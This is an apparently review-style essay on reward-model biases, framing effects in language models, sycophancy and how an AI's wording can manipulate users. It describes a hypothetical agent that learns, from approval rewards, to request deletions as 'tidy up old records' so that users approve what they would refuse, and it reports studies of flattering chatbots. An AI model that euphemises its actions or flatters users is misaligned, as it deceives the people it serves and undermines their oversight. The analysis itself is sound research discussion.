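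When a prompt was in the dialect, the models still favoured replies in mainstream English. This may not be wrong. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. They conclude that developers should give speakers a say in how chatbots reply to them. A developer who trained reward models to ignore dialect would remove the error about the phone PIN, but still wouldn't know which reply these users want.

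### Length and confidence

Raters often favour longer responses, and reward models learn this preference. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that every reward model it tested favoured the longer of two short scenarios about moral choices. Each extra token added between 0.07 and 0.14 to the log-odds of being preferred, so ten extra tokens would raise a scenario's chance of being preferred from 50% to between 67% and 80%. But adjusting for length changed the models' accuracy on this task by at most three percentage points, because the two scenarios were usually almost equally long. The same bias could matter much more in training a chatbot, whose answers can be any length.

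Longer answers aren't always worse, since they may contain an example or a warning that the user needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also reports that answers grew longer in systems that score them against a checklist instead of using a model of human preferences. In one such system, criteria that reward an answer for including something carried about 90% of the total weight, and longer answers met more of them.

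*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) addresses biases related to length and several other features that software can count, including paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks. However, counting exclamation marks doesn't distinguish a sincere "Congratulations!" from an empty "Sure!".

Confidence is a clearer problem than length. Mire and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues as evidence that preference data and reward models are biased against expressions of uncertainty. Such a bias could lead a reward model to score a confident wrong answer above a hedged one, even though the hedge is more useful because it alerts the user to check. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to sound sure even when it had no reason to be.

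### Preferences that reward models miss

A reward model can also respond too little to wording. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adapt when the prompt makes clear what style the user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in features such as formality, length and technical detail, then wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. One task was to define armed robbery. A prompt asking for a precise legal definition suited a short, formal response, while a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers suited a long, casual one.

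Under this design, a reward model that always ranked the same four responses in the same order would pick the right response 25% of the time, because its top choice would suit only one of the four prompts. In pairwise comparisons it would be right exactly half the time, since each response in a pair is the right one for its own prompt.

Zhou and Li tested 24 models. The highest accuracy was 70% in pairwise comparisons and 49% in choosing among all four responses. One model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) scored 55% and 31%, barely better than a model that applied the same preferences every time.

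Zhou and Li also phrased each request in three ways and checked whether a model ranked the four responses identically each time. The model with the best pairwise score gave identical rankings for 58% of requests, while a large general-purpose model that nearly matched its accuracy did so for only 16%. Consistency alone is not enough, because a reward model that ignored the request would be perfectly consistent but would never adapt to anyone.

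Language models wrote both the requests and the responses, so the test may not reflect how real users express their tastes. Real users would probably be less explicit, which would make the task harder. The researchers checked a random 20% of the tasks by hand.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with 2,830 questions, each with a list of points that mattered to the person who asked it. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. Human checkers rated how well the answers met the person's needs, giving about 4.9 out of 5 to those that covered the points and about 1.5 to those that avoided them. Both kinds scored above 4 on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the answers that covered the points scored somewhat higher.

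The highest accuracy any reward model reached in any of the three subject areas was 76%. But Ma and colleagues gave the models no information about the user in this test, so we can't tell from it whether the models would have followed a preference they had been given. They probably made many of their correct choices by favoring answers that covered points almost anyone would want.

Ma and colleagues also tested adding each user's past questions to the prompt. This lowered the reward models' accuracy, perhaps because they had never seen such material in training. When the researchers trained a separate model to turn this history into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level. The reward models could therefore make some use of personal preferences when these were stated explicitly.

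In these results and the tests of paraphrases and dialect, reward models' scores change when an answer is put in a box but often fail to reflect a request for plain language. Making the models less sensitive to all wording would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

One remedy is to train a reward model on added comparisons that show which differences matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called Crome. It divides an answer's features into causal ones, such as factual accuracy and relevance, which affect its quality, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which only tend to accompany good answers. It assumes that an answer's true quality depends only on the causal features.

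They first ask a language model which features make an answer to a given question good. The model then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one of these features while changing as little else as possible. For example, it might introduce a factual error into an accurate answer. The original and the rewrite form a new training pair, with the one that is better on that feature labelled as preferred.

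To teach the reward model what to ignore, Srivastava and colleagues attach two answers to an unrelated question. For example, the warm and blunt replies about the presentation might both appear under a question about boiling an egg. Because neither reply answers that question, they label the pair a tie. Unlike methods that correct for length or bold text, this doesn't require anyone to list the spurious features beforehand.

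Finally, they keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original comparisons. If Δ is the score gap between the two answers in a pair, training minimises

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

In the first sum, Δ is the better answer's score minus the worse one's, so training widens that gap. The second sum is over ties, where training shrinks the gap towards zero. Srivastava and colleagues set λ, the weight on ties, to 1.

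The warmth example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a developer has 100 comparisons of the warm and blunt replies, 70 of which favour the warm one, and adds 100 ties between the same replies under the original question. Each tie counts as half a win for each reply, so the warm reply's win rate becomes (70 + 50)/200, or 60%. Its lead in reward falls from 0.85 to about 0.41, and the blunt reply with better advice now beats it 52% of the time instead of 41%. Crome's ties use unrelated questions, so their effect on the original pair depends on how the reward model generalises.

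Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. These are the RewardBench results for a Bradley-Terry reward model built on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters:

| Type of question | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
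| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Crome beat RRM on safety and reasoning in all six combinations of base model and training method tested, but did worse on ordinary chat in five and on difficult chat in three. In one of the six combinations, it also beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of altered input from *reWordBench*.

The improvement carried over to choosing the best of 32 responses to each prompt. GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's 22%, with ties for the rest. GPT-4 may be biased towards certain styles, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison by people would be.

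### What else invariance removes

Crome treats warmth as spurious unless the language model lists it, or something like empathy, among the features of a good answer. If the user is panicking, the language model might well list it, and Crome would then teach the reward model to value warmth. The language model's list therefore determines whether a preference about wording survives. Raters' choices remain in the training data, but the pairs Crome adds can outweigh them.

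Another version of Crome makes the assumption more explicit. It rewrites the losing answer in a comparison to match the winner's content while keeping its own style, then labels the rewritten answer and the winner as a tie. If raters had picked the winner partly for its warmth, the new label would contradict their judgment. This version did best on *reWordBench*, as expected, since that benchmark rewards a model for ignoring changes in style.

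Wu and colleagues have a simpler remedy. They paraphrase each response, and penalise the reward model for scoring the two versions differently:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here *s* is the human score for response *y*, *ỹ* is the paraphrase, and α, which they set to 10, is the penalty strength. Suppose people had rated the warm reply one point above the blunt one, and a developer fitted both ratings but treated the replies as paraphrases. Applying the penalty once to the pair would shrink the gap from 1 to 1/(1 + 2α), or about 0.05. The method doesn't distinguish differences that people care about from those they would call noise, and depends entirely on which texts the developer counts as equivalent.

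The penalty made the reward model steadier at some cost:

| Type of question | Ordinary, original items | With penalty, original items | Ordinary, altered items | With penalty, altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Accuracy on the original items fell in every category. The penalty may have removed real preferences, or it may have removed shortcuts, such as the boxes in the maths items, in which case the original accuracy overstated the model's ability. Wu and colleagues favour the second explanation. They found that responses chosen with the model trained with the penalty won up to 59% of comparisons against those chosen with the ordinary one, but the judge was the same language model that had written the paraphrases.

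The best evidence that such methods can remove people's preferences comes from work on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues of two methods that weaken the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where human annotators favoured the longer response. On those prompts, the methods had removed a preference the annotators expressed, though not necessarily one they would defend on reflection. The paper also argues that reward models rely on several features like length at once, so correcting one can lead a chatbot in training to exploit another. For example, a penalty on length might lead it to sound more confident instead.

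Zhou and Li did not test Crome or the paraphrase penalty, so we don't know whether either makes reward models worse at following requests about style. The risk is greatest if a developer decides that two responses are equivalent without looking at the prompt. For example, a formal and a casual definition of armed robbery may contain the same facts, but they aren't interchangeable for someone about to speak to teenagers.

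A developer could check for this loss before adopting either method. The developer would tell people that the warm and blunt replies give the same advice, ask whether they still prefer one, and repeat this for other such pairs. The developer would then keep the pairs where people still have a preference out of training, and compare the score gaps before and after adding the ties or the penalty. If the gap for the boxed maths answers closes and the gap for the warm reply remains, the method has worked as intended.

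## Do trained models pass framing effects on to the people who use them?

The biases in a reward model's scores affect users only if the chatbot trained on those scores learns them. The chatbot can then pass on a framing effect by giving different advice to two people who describe the same problem differently, or by wording accurate information in a way that leads a user to a bad decision.

### Same choice, different answer

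Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 language models a life-or-death vote worded in two ways. In the first version, anyone who chooses option A survives, and anyone who chooses option B dies if fewer than half choose B. In the second, those who chose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The consequences are the same, except that the second version doesn't cover an exact tie. Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B 4.3% of the time with the first wording and 68.8% with the second.

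The size of the change varied a lot between developers. Three Mistral models never chose B with the first wording and always chose it with the second. Three DeepSeek models went from choosing B 25% of the time to 35%, which could be chance.

Option A is safe whatever anyone else does. This is explicit in the first version, but readers of the second have to work it out. When models reasoned before answering the second version, they chose B 25% of the time, compared with 81% when they did not. So many of the answers given without reasoning may have come from models that hadn't worked out the consequences, although the two groups probably contained different models. The wording may also have changed what the models predicted about other voters, just as the name "Community Game" seems to change people's predictions about others. Anyone who expects most others to choose B can safely choose it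 too, and anyone who thinks the vote will be close may choose B to save the others who chose it.

Wang and Zhang used only one wording of each version, so they couldn't measure how much the models would have varied between two neutral wordings. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) included that comparison in *Framing Matters*. They took about 24,000 two-way choices from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They then used a language model to reframe the choices in three ways: describing the situation in terms of particular values, presenting one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as long-term, or describing one option more vividly. The table gives the share of choices that three small models reversed after each kind of reframing, and then after a plain paraphrase.

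| Kind of frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% vs 18.0% | 36.3% vs 21.4% | 47.2% vs 21.5% |
| Time | 30.2% vs 23.3% | 23.0% vs 15.9% | 37.9% vs 19.8% |
| Vividness | 17.4% vs 18.5% | 8.6% vs 11.3% | 14.0% vs 14.0% |

Vivid language had no more effect than a paraphrase. The other two frames had more, but the researchers aimed each frame at the option the model had not chosen, so the figures measure deliberate attempts to change the model's choice rather than the effect of ordinary differences in phrasing. Some of the value frames may also have changed the facts. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a moderator could reasonably treat the two differently.

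Hwang and colleagues then tried to make the models steadier by changing their hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. They asked each model what values it uses to make decisions, and recorded the direction *w* in which its hidden state pointed as it read the question. They also found the four directions *v*₁ to *v*₄ in which hidden states moved most when the time frame or the vividness changed. When the model had to decide, they replaced its hidden state *h* with

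$$h' = (h + \alpha w) - \sum_{i=1}^{4} \big[(h + \alpha w) \cdot v_i\big]\, v_i$$

This pushes the state towards the model's stated values, with strength α, and removes its components along the four framing directions. A prompt also told the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull. Across all frames, reversals fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral. Merely instructing the models to judge objectively raised reversals to just over 50% in all three. Random answers would give about the same figure, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' choices in general.

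A model can be steady and still wrong if it always gives the same bad answer. Removing the directions linked to time could also make a model less responsive to real urgency, such as when a triage patient will die within minutes.

### Numbers that someone has already filled in

An AI agent that books travel or manages a budget often works with forms that already contain a suggested value. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) tested how such defaults affect seven models in two four-player games. In one game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, which collapses if the group takes too much. In the other, each player contributes up to 30 tokens to a common project, and everyone's contribution is lost unless the total reaches 60.

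The researchers read off the probability that a model gave to each number, with and without a default. They defined the pull of a default *d* as

$$\text{pull} = P(d \text{ when pre-filled}) - P(d \text{ with no default})$$

They presented each default in four ways, all of which left the model free to pick another number.

| How the prompt presented the number | Average pull when taking | Average pull when contributing |
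|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but can be changed | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled, to keep or replace | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, but select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by the system | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Some models' choices changed far more than these averages. When the default was to take 18 tokens, Llama 3.3 gave that number a probability of at least 0.99 under three of the wordings and 0.00 under the one that invited it to select whatever it preferred. That wording weakened the effect of both cooperative and harmful defaults.

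Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than which model is used. This is too strong for the contribution game, where two of the seven models barely responded to any default, however it was worded. Responding to a default is also not always a mistake. A player may learn something about what the designers consider sensible from "The system suggests 18", as a patient may learn something from a doctor's choice of words. But the models also followed a default of 26 tokens, which has no strategic justification in the game. GPT-5.4 gave 26 a probability of 0.27 when the prompt used the word "pre-selected" and 0.88 when it used "pre-filled", and it is hard to see what a player could learn from that difference.

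### Is preference training to blame?

None of these three studies can show that training on human preferences caused the effects. The researchers tested finished models, which had learned from human writing long before any rater compared their answers, and people respond to frames throughout that writing. Wang and Zhang describe their study as observational for this reason, and Montero-Porras and colleagues make no claim about the cause. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would need to give a model the same pairs of prompts just before and just after that stage and see whether the gap between its answers grew.

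*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) did compare models before and after alignment training, though on a different task. The researchers collected 120 pairs of models, each with a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and an aligned version from the same developer. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, including bargaining over money, haggling over a price and repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The researchers gave each model the history of a game up to a person's decision and recorded the probabilities it assigned to answers such as "accept" and "reject".

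Excluding pairs with unusable predictions left 235 comparisons. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of them, and the aligned model's in 22. When both models received the same prompt, the base model still did better about five times as often as the aligned model, so the difference was not due to format.

The result reversed in simpler settings. Aligned models predicted better for 57 of 71 pairs in single-round games, and for 62 of 90 pairs in lottery choices. Even in bargaining, aligned models did better by 61 to 32 in the first round, then did worse by 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. Shapira and colleagues argue that training on people's approval teaches a model how people think one should behave. That helps to predict a first offer, but is less useful once someone has been cheated and wants revenge, which people often pursue but raters would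 be unlikely to endorse.

This matters for the proposal to model norms and expectations. An aligned model may predict reasonably well what people consider appropriate, but poorly what they will do when someone breaks the norm. The study doesn't show that alignment causes framing effects, because it didn't compare equivalent descriptions of the same choice. Its aligned models had usually been trained on both example answers and preferences, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the two. Many of the pairs also come from the same model families, so they are not fully independent.

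### Accurate information, worse decisions

A user can be misled even if the chatbot's own judgement is sound. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, use the term rhetorical misalignment for the loss a person suffers when an AI's wording leads to a worse decision than rational use of the same information would. Let *R*\*_ℓ be the average payoff of a perfectly rational person who receives the AI's information in wording ℓ, and *R*_ℓ the average payoff of the actual person. Then

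$$\text{loss} = R^*_\ell - R_\ell$$

and rhetorical misalignment occurs when this is above zero. Cheng and colleagues also define *R*_∅, the payoff of a rational person without the AI, so that *R*\*_ℓ − *R*_∅ is what the information is worth at best.

Suppose a treatment gains a patient 10 points if it works and loses them 10 if it fails, while doing nothing is worth 0. It works for 40% of patients. Its expected value is 4 − 6 = −2, so a physician who knows only this shouldn't use it, and *R*_∅ is 0. An AI can tell her which half of her patients have a 70% chance of success and which half have a 10% chance. Treating the first half is worth 7 − 3 = 4 each, or 2 when averaged over all patients, so *R*\*_ℓ is 2. If the AI dwells on the failures and she treats only half of the promising patients, she averages 1 point per patient and the loss is 1. If its tone is so encouraging that she treats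 everyone, she averages −2 and the loss is 4, so she would have done better without the AI even though everything it told her was true.

Cheng and colleagues tested for such losses using questions from the US medical licensing exam. They recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered a question, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer. Across 939 trials, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. People switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of trials, averaged across the models. The rate was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.6% for the worst of the small models.

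These figures can't show the effect of wording. Nobody read the same information in different words, and many of the analyses were wrong. People who had started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model's answer was wrong and 5.6% of the time when the model's answer was right. In their explanations, participants most often cited trust in the AI as an expert, which could have the same effect however the AI phrased its answer. One participant gave up a correct answer about a patient with earwax and good hearing after the analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. That may be a matter of emphasis, but the analysis also introduced a new consideration.

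The researchers used a simulation to isolate the effect of wording. They gave every model the same list of factual claims about each question and had it write an analysis from them. Another language model then read the analysis and answered the question twice, once instructed to reason like an ideal statistician and once instructed to show human biases. The two answers differed on 1% to 3% of questions when the strongest models wrote the analysis, and on 9% to 16% when the small models did.

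Even here, the texts may not have contained the same information. The rational reader was right 94% of the time with text from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 75% of the time with text from one of the small models. An ideal reader would have done equally well with both texts if they had contained the same facts, so either the small model lost or garbled some facts, or its wording swayed the rational reader too. The definition compares a person with a perfect reasoner, so it also counts mistakes she would have made under any wording. Comparing the wording she saw with the best alternative would measure the effect of the AI's choice of words more directly.

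The same experiments come closest to testing preference training, because the developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, released versions from successive training stages. The two simulated readers disagreed on 16.0% of questions when given text from the version trained only on example answers, and on 8.6% when given text from the version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation. Cheng and colleagues also let four sets of models choose their facts as well as their words. Preference training narrowed the gap between the two readers' accuracy in three of the sets and widened it in the fourth. On this limited evidence, preference training doesn't generally make a model's wording more harmful.

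### Being told that you are right

The evidence against preference training is stronger for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues documented it in several leading chatbots. They found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one, so training on such judgements could reward sycophancy.

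In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people talk to chatbots about conflicts with others. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more eager to use it again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reinforce the flattery that had these effects.

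Flattery isn't purely a framing effect, because telling a user she was right changes the verdict as well as the wording. A chatbot could acknowledge that a user's argument with her sister was painful and still say that she owes her sister an apology. A developer can therefore reward warmth without rewarding agreement, but only by collecting comparisons in which either warmth or agreement varies while the other stays the same.

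Careful reasoning may not protect users either. Chandra and colleagues (2026) argue that a sycophantic chatbot can lead even an ideal Bayesian reasoner into a delusional spiral. The formula for rhetorical misalignment could miss this harm. If the chatbot's selective agreement would also mislead a rational user, her decision may not differ from the actual user's.

### When the speaker gains from the wording

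Someone who benefits from a decision and knows how wording affects it has a reason to choose words for their effect. *Playing with words* (Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales, 2021) tested whether people do this in the six-verb dictator game. This time, recipients chose which instructions the dictator would read, and dictators didn't know that anyone had chosen. Based on the earlier results, a recipient could expect 15 of the 50 cents if the dictator read "steal" and 2.5 cents if it was "boost".

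Among 332 recipients, more chose "steal" than chance would predict, and fewer chose "boost". In a further experiment, 50% of the recipients who picked "steal" expected the money, compared with 25% of those who picked "boost". The researchers then let both recipients and dictators choose between these two verbs. Half of the recipients picked "steal", compared with 30.5% of the dictators, so recipients did not pick it just because they liked the word.

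From that difference, Capraro and colleagues estimate that about 20% of people choose the wording strategically. That figure may include some dictators who picked "boost" because it made keeping the money easier to justify. The share is small, given that one verb pays six times as much as the other. But these people chose once and never learned how other verbs would have done. A system in training can try each wording thousands of times and receive a reward after each attempt, so it can learn which phrases work without knowing why or intending to deceive.

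Take the AI agent that asks permission either to "tidy up old records" or to "permanently delete 400 files". Suppose users approve the first request 80% of the time and the second 50% of the time, and the developer gives one point of reward for each approval. If the agent starts out using the two phrases equally often and the drift penalty is 0.1, training makes the vaguer phrase

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{0.8 - 0.5}{0.1}\right) = \sigma(3) \approx 95\%$$

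of its requests. Users would go on approving deletions that many of them would have refused if the agent had described them plainly.

The core of the manipulation argument is that a system rewarded for how people respond to wording gains a way to steer them. Capraro and colleagues, who want utility functions to include language, warn that others could use AI's skill with text to manipulate users for ulterior motives.

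They also cite a 2022 paper by Ścigała and colleagues as showing that people who score high on honesty and humility become willing to take a bribe when it is called a "cooperation act". Capraro, who co-wrote that paper, describes the result similarly in his own review. But the version they cite is a Stage 1 registered report, which normally sets out a plan before researchers collect the main data, so it is weak evidence for that result.

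Other bribery games give mixed results. Barr and Serra (2008), in *The effects of externalities and framing on bribery*, compared an abstract game with the same game presented as petty corruption. When bribes did serious harm to third parties, the corruption wording made people less likely to offer them but had no effect on whether people accepted them. Gaggero, Appleton and Song (2018), in *Framing effects on bribery behaviour*, repeated the experiment and found strong framing effects in Uganda but not in China. *Efecto de marco en un juego de coimas* (2020) suggests that labels with a negative moral tone could discourage corrupt acts. If so, a system could use framing for good ends as well as bad ones, but framing it learned from users in one country might fail or have a different effect in another.

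The manipulation argument also depends on whether models learn which wording changes people's decisions, which is not always the wording people like. "Steal" gets recipients the most money because it is unpleasant, but raters who compared instructions for tone would probably prefer "donate". A chatbot trained on such ratings would learn to please its readers, which would teach it only some of what it needs to know to steer them. When the reward depends on the decision itself, as when a user approves an agent's request, buys a product or comes back the next day, the wording that earns the reward is also the wording that influences the decision. The argument is therefore more worrying for agents and commercial assistants that learn from what users do than for a chatbot that learns from raters who have nothing at stake.

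For the same reason, filtering wording effects out of raters' judgements would be only a partial defence. The agent in the example learned its euphemism from approvals, and would have learned it even if the reward model scored both phrases equally. A developer would have to change what earns the reward, for instance by counting only approvals that users stand by after seeing which files are gone.

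### No wording is neutral

A defender of wording preferences can reply that a chatbot always has to choose some words. If a patient asks about an operation, "90 of 100 patients survive" encourages her and "10 of 100 die" alarms her. Giving both figures is better, but one has to come first, and giving neither leaves her worse informed. If every choice of words influences her, influence alone can't make manipulation wrong.

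Training a model to be indifferent doesn't avoid the choice either. When two sentences score equally, the training formula leaves their relative frequency as it was in the starting model. The patient then hears whichever sentence was more common in the text the model learned from, even though nobody has judged it to be the right one for her.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't make all wordings equally acceptable. A form can leave a field blank instead of filling in 26 tokens, and an agent can state how many files it will delete. Some wordings also give people false beliefs that other wordings wouldn't, even when every word is true. The reply implies that a system needs a standard for choosing between wordings, and that "don't influence the user" can't be that standard.

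Cheng and colleagues' formula suggests choosing the wording that leads to the best decisions. That works for exam questions, which have right answers. It is riskier for the patient, because the best decision depends on how much she minds each outcome. In the treatment example, failure counted as −10 points. For a patient who minds failure three times as much, it counts as −30, so treatment with a 70% chance of success is worth 7 − 9 = −2 points, and she has good reason to refuse it. A system that had learned to word its answers so that patients with a 70% chance accept would lead her to accept too. That would be steering her, as the agent did with its euphemism, although the developer's intentions would be better.

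Another standard is whether the wording would still work if the person knew why the system had chosen it. Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales suspect that dictators who learned that the recipient had picked the word "steal" might feel manipulated and give less. A user who learned that an agent said "tidy up" because that phrase wins more approvals would probably object too. The patient might not mind learning that her chatbot mentioned survival first to avoid frightening her, as long as it also gave her the number of deaths. The system could apply this standard without knowing which treatment is best for her, but it would need some knowledge of what people would object to, and patients may disagree about that. A developer who turned this standard into a written rule against misleading framing would still have to decide what counts as misleading when both sentences are true.

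## How could a target include norms and expectations?

Two true sentences can mislead a patient to different degrees, depending on what she thinks they imply. A rule against misleading framing therefore needs an account of how listeners interpret words and what speakers owe listeners. Researchers and developers have proposed several such accounts, from equations to long written documents.

### Informing, being kind and seeming to be both

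Yoon and colleagues published a model of polite speech in 2020, in which a speaker has to comment on someone's work, such as a friend's cake. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, give the speaker's utility from saying *y* as

$$U(y) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \log P(s \mid y) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, E[V(s) \mid y] + \omega_{\text{pre}} \log P(\phi \mid y)$$

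Here *s* is the number of stars the speaker thinks the cake deserves, and the probabilities describe what the listener would infer from *y*. The first term rewards words that reveal the speaker's true opinion. The second rewards words that make the listener infer a high rating, true or not. The third rewards words that make the speaker seem to have a particular mix of motives, φ, which is 1 for someone who cares only about informing and 0 for someone who cares only about kindness. The three weights ω set how much each goal matters. The speaker usually picks a phrase with high utility.

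The listener guesses a speaker's motives by imagining a simpler speaker who maximises φ log *P*(*s* | *y*) + (1 − φ) *E*[*V*(*s*) | *y*]. In an invented example, the cake deserves one star, and the listener thinks it must be worth either one or five.

| What the speaker says | Chance the listener infers one star | Average stars inferred | Score if φ = 0.9 | Score if φ = 0.7 | Score if φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
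| "Terrible" | 95% | 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| "Not amazing" | 70% | 2.2 | −0.10 | 0.41 | 1.18 |
| "Amazing" | 5% | 4.8 | −2.22 | −0.66 | 1.68 |

The blunt word scores best for a speaker who cares mostly about informing, the lie for one who cares mostly about kindness, and the hint for one who cares about both. Someone who hears "not amazing" can therefore guess that the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind. In the original experiment, people asked to be both did use more indirect phrases like this about bad work.

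For the operation, this model scores one sentence higher than the other only if patients draw different conclusions from "90 survive" and "10 die". If a patient infers the same death rate from both, the first two terms are equal. A simpler speaker would then use the sentences equally often whatever her motives, so neither reveals anything about φ, and the third term is equal as well. A developer could check whether the conclusions differ by asking patients what they think a doctor who says "10 die" believes about the operation. But the model has no term for the distress that the word "die" may cause a patient who draws the right conclusion.

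A bigger problem is that the second term rewards false comfort. Many people would forgive a speaker who calls a bad cake amazing, but not a chatbot that makes a dangerous operation sound safe. The weights would have to differ between these cases, and the model has no rule for setting them. People's own weights also depend on their aims. Those asked to be informative projected a φ of 0.49, compared with 0.37 for those asked to be kind and 0.36 for those asked to be both.

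Murthy and colleagues used the model to measure language models rather than train them. They gave each one the same kind of scenario with eight possible comments, and worked out which weights best explained its choices. When they told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, the fitted φ fell sharply and the weight on appearances rose. The weights on informing and on kindness itself were low. They had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, but they did not test it on a model deliberately trained to flatter, so interpreting the pattern as sycophancy is plausible but unconfirmed.

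They also followed the weights through preference training, using two small open models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasised instruction-following and truthfulness led to a higher weight on informing than feedback that emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness, which generally led to a higher weight on kindness. But differences between the two models persisted whichever feedback they received, much as reward models keep some of the word preferences of the models they start from. So a developer can't count on getting a particular balance by choosing the right raters.

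Choosing among eight set phrases is very different from writing a reply, and Murthy and colleagues had trouble extending the method. Smaller language models couldn't produce alternative comments that covered the whole range from one star to five. For now, the model is more useful for checking whether training has made a chatbot too eager to please than as a target.

### Moral agents that ignore words

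A developer can also write down a utility function and train a model to maximise it. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They started with a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. As first mover, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people, and its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. Cooperation stayed high whether the prompt described the model as self-interested or morally motivated.

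The researchers then trained two versions of it, each on 400 worked solutions. One version was to maximise its own expected payoff. The other was to maximise

$$u(x) = (1-\kappa)\,E[\pi \mid x, b] + \kappa\,E[\pi \mid x, x]$$

where π is the player's own payoff, *x* its strategy and *b* its beliefs about the other player's strategy. The second half is what the player would earn if the other player followed the same strategy, an idea taken from Kant's principle of acting only on rules that everyone could follow. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5, which gives the two halves equal weight.

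In one of their sample problems, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. The player is equally likely to move first or second, and believes that others cooperate 33% of the time when they move first and 28% of the time after seeing cooperation. Two strategies both open with cooperation and answer defection with defection, but one returns cooperation while the other exploits it by defecting. Exploiting is better for a self-interested player, at 51.2 to 49.7. Returning cooperation is better for the moral player, at 65.3 to 56.6, because two players who both exploited would do worse than two who both returned cooperation.

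The training partly worked. The moral version cooperated in return 89% of the time, and the self-interested version never did. But the self-interested version always cooperated when it moved first, even when that was the worse choice given its stated beliefs.

The moral utility function includes strategies, beliefs and payoffs, but no descriptions. Renaming the two moves "help" and "betray" would leave all the numbers in the sample problem the same. A name could still matter by changing *b*, as "Community Game" seems to. But Lu and colleagues used the same beliefs in every training example, so no example showed the agent a label changing an expectation, and the moral half of the function doesn't include *b*.

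The six-verb dictator game shows how far this is from ordinary morality. Suppose each player is equally likely to be the dictator, as Lu and colleagues assume for the roles in their games. Each player then earns 25 cents on average, whether both would keep the 50 cents or both would give it away. The moral half of the function therefore scores the two choices equally, while the selfish half scores keeping the money higher. An agent that followed the formula would keep the money under every label, even "steal".

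Ignoring labels helps when the person who writes them has an interest in the decision. For example, it would protect an agent from recipients who choose the word "steal" because it benefits them. Lu and colleagues had their agents set prices under two sets of instructions, and found that the moral version's prices changed least. But one set stressed protecting long-run profit, and the other said that undercutting a rival increases sales. An agent should respond to different advice, so this doesn't test whether it ignores mere wording. A trained language model may also react to the words even if the formula used to train it doesn't depend on them.

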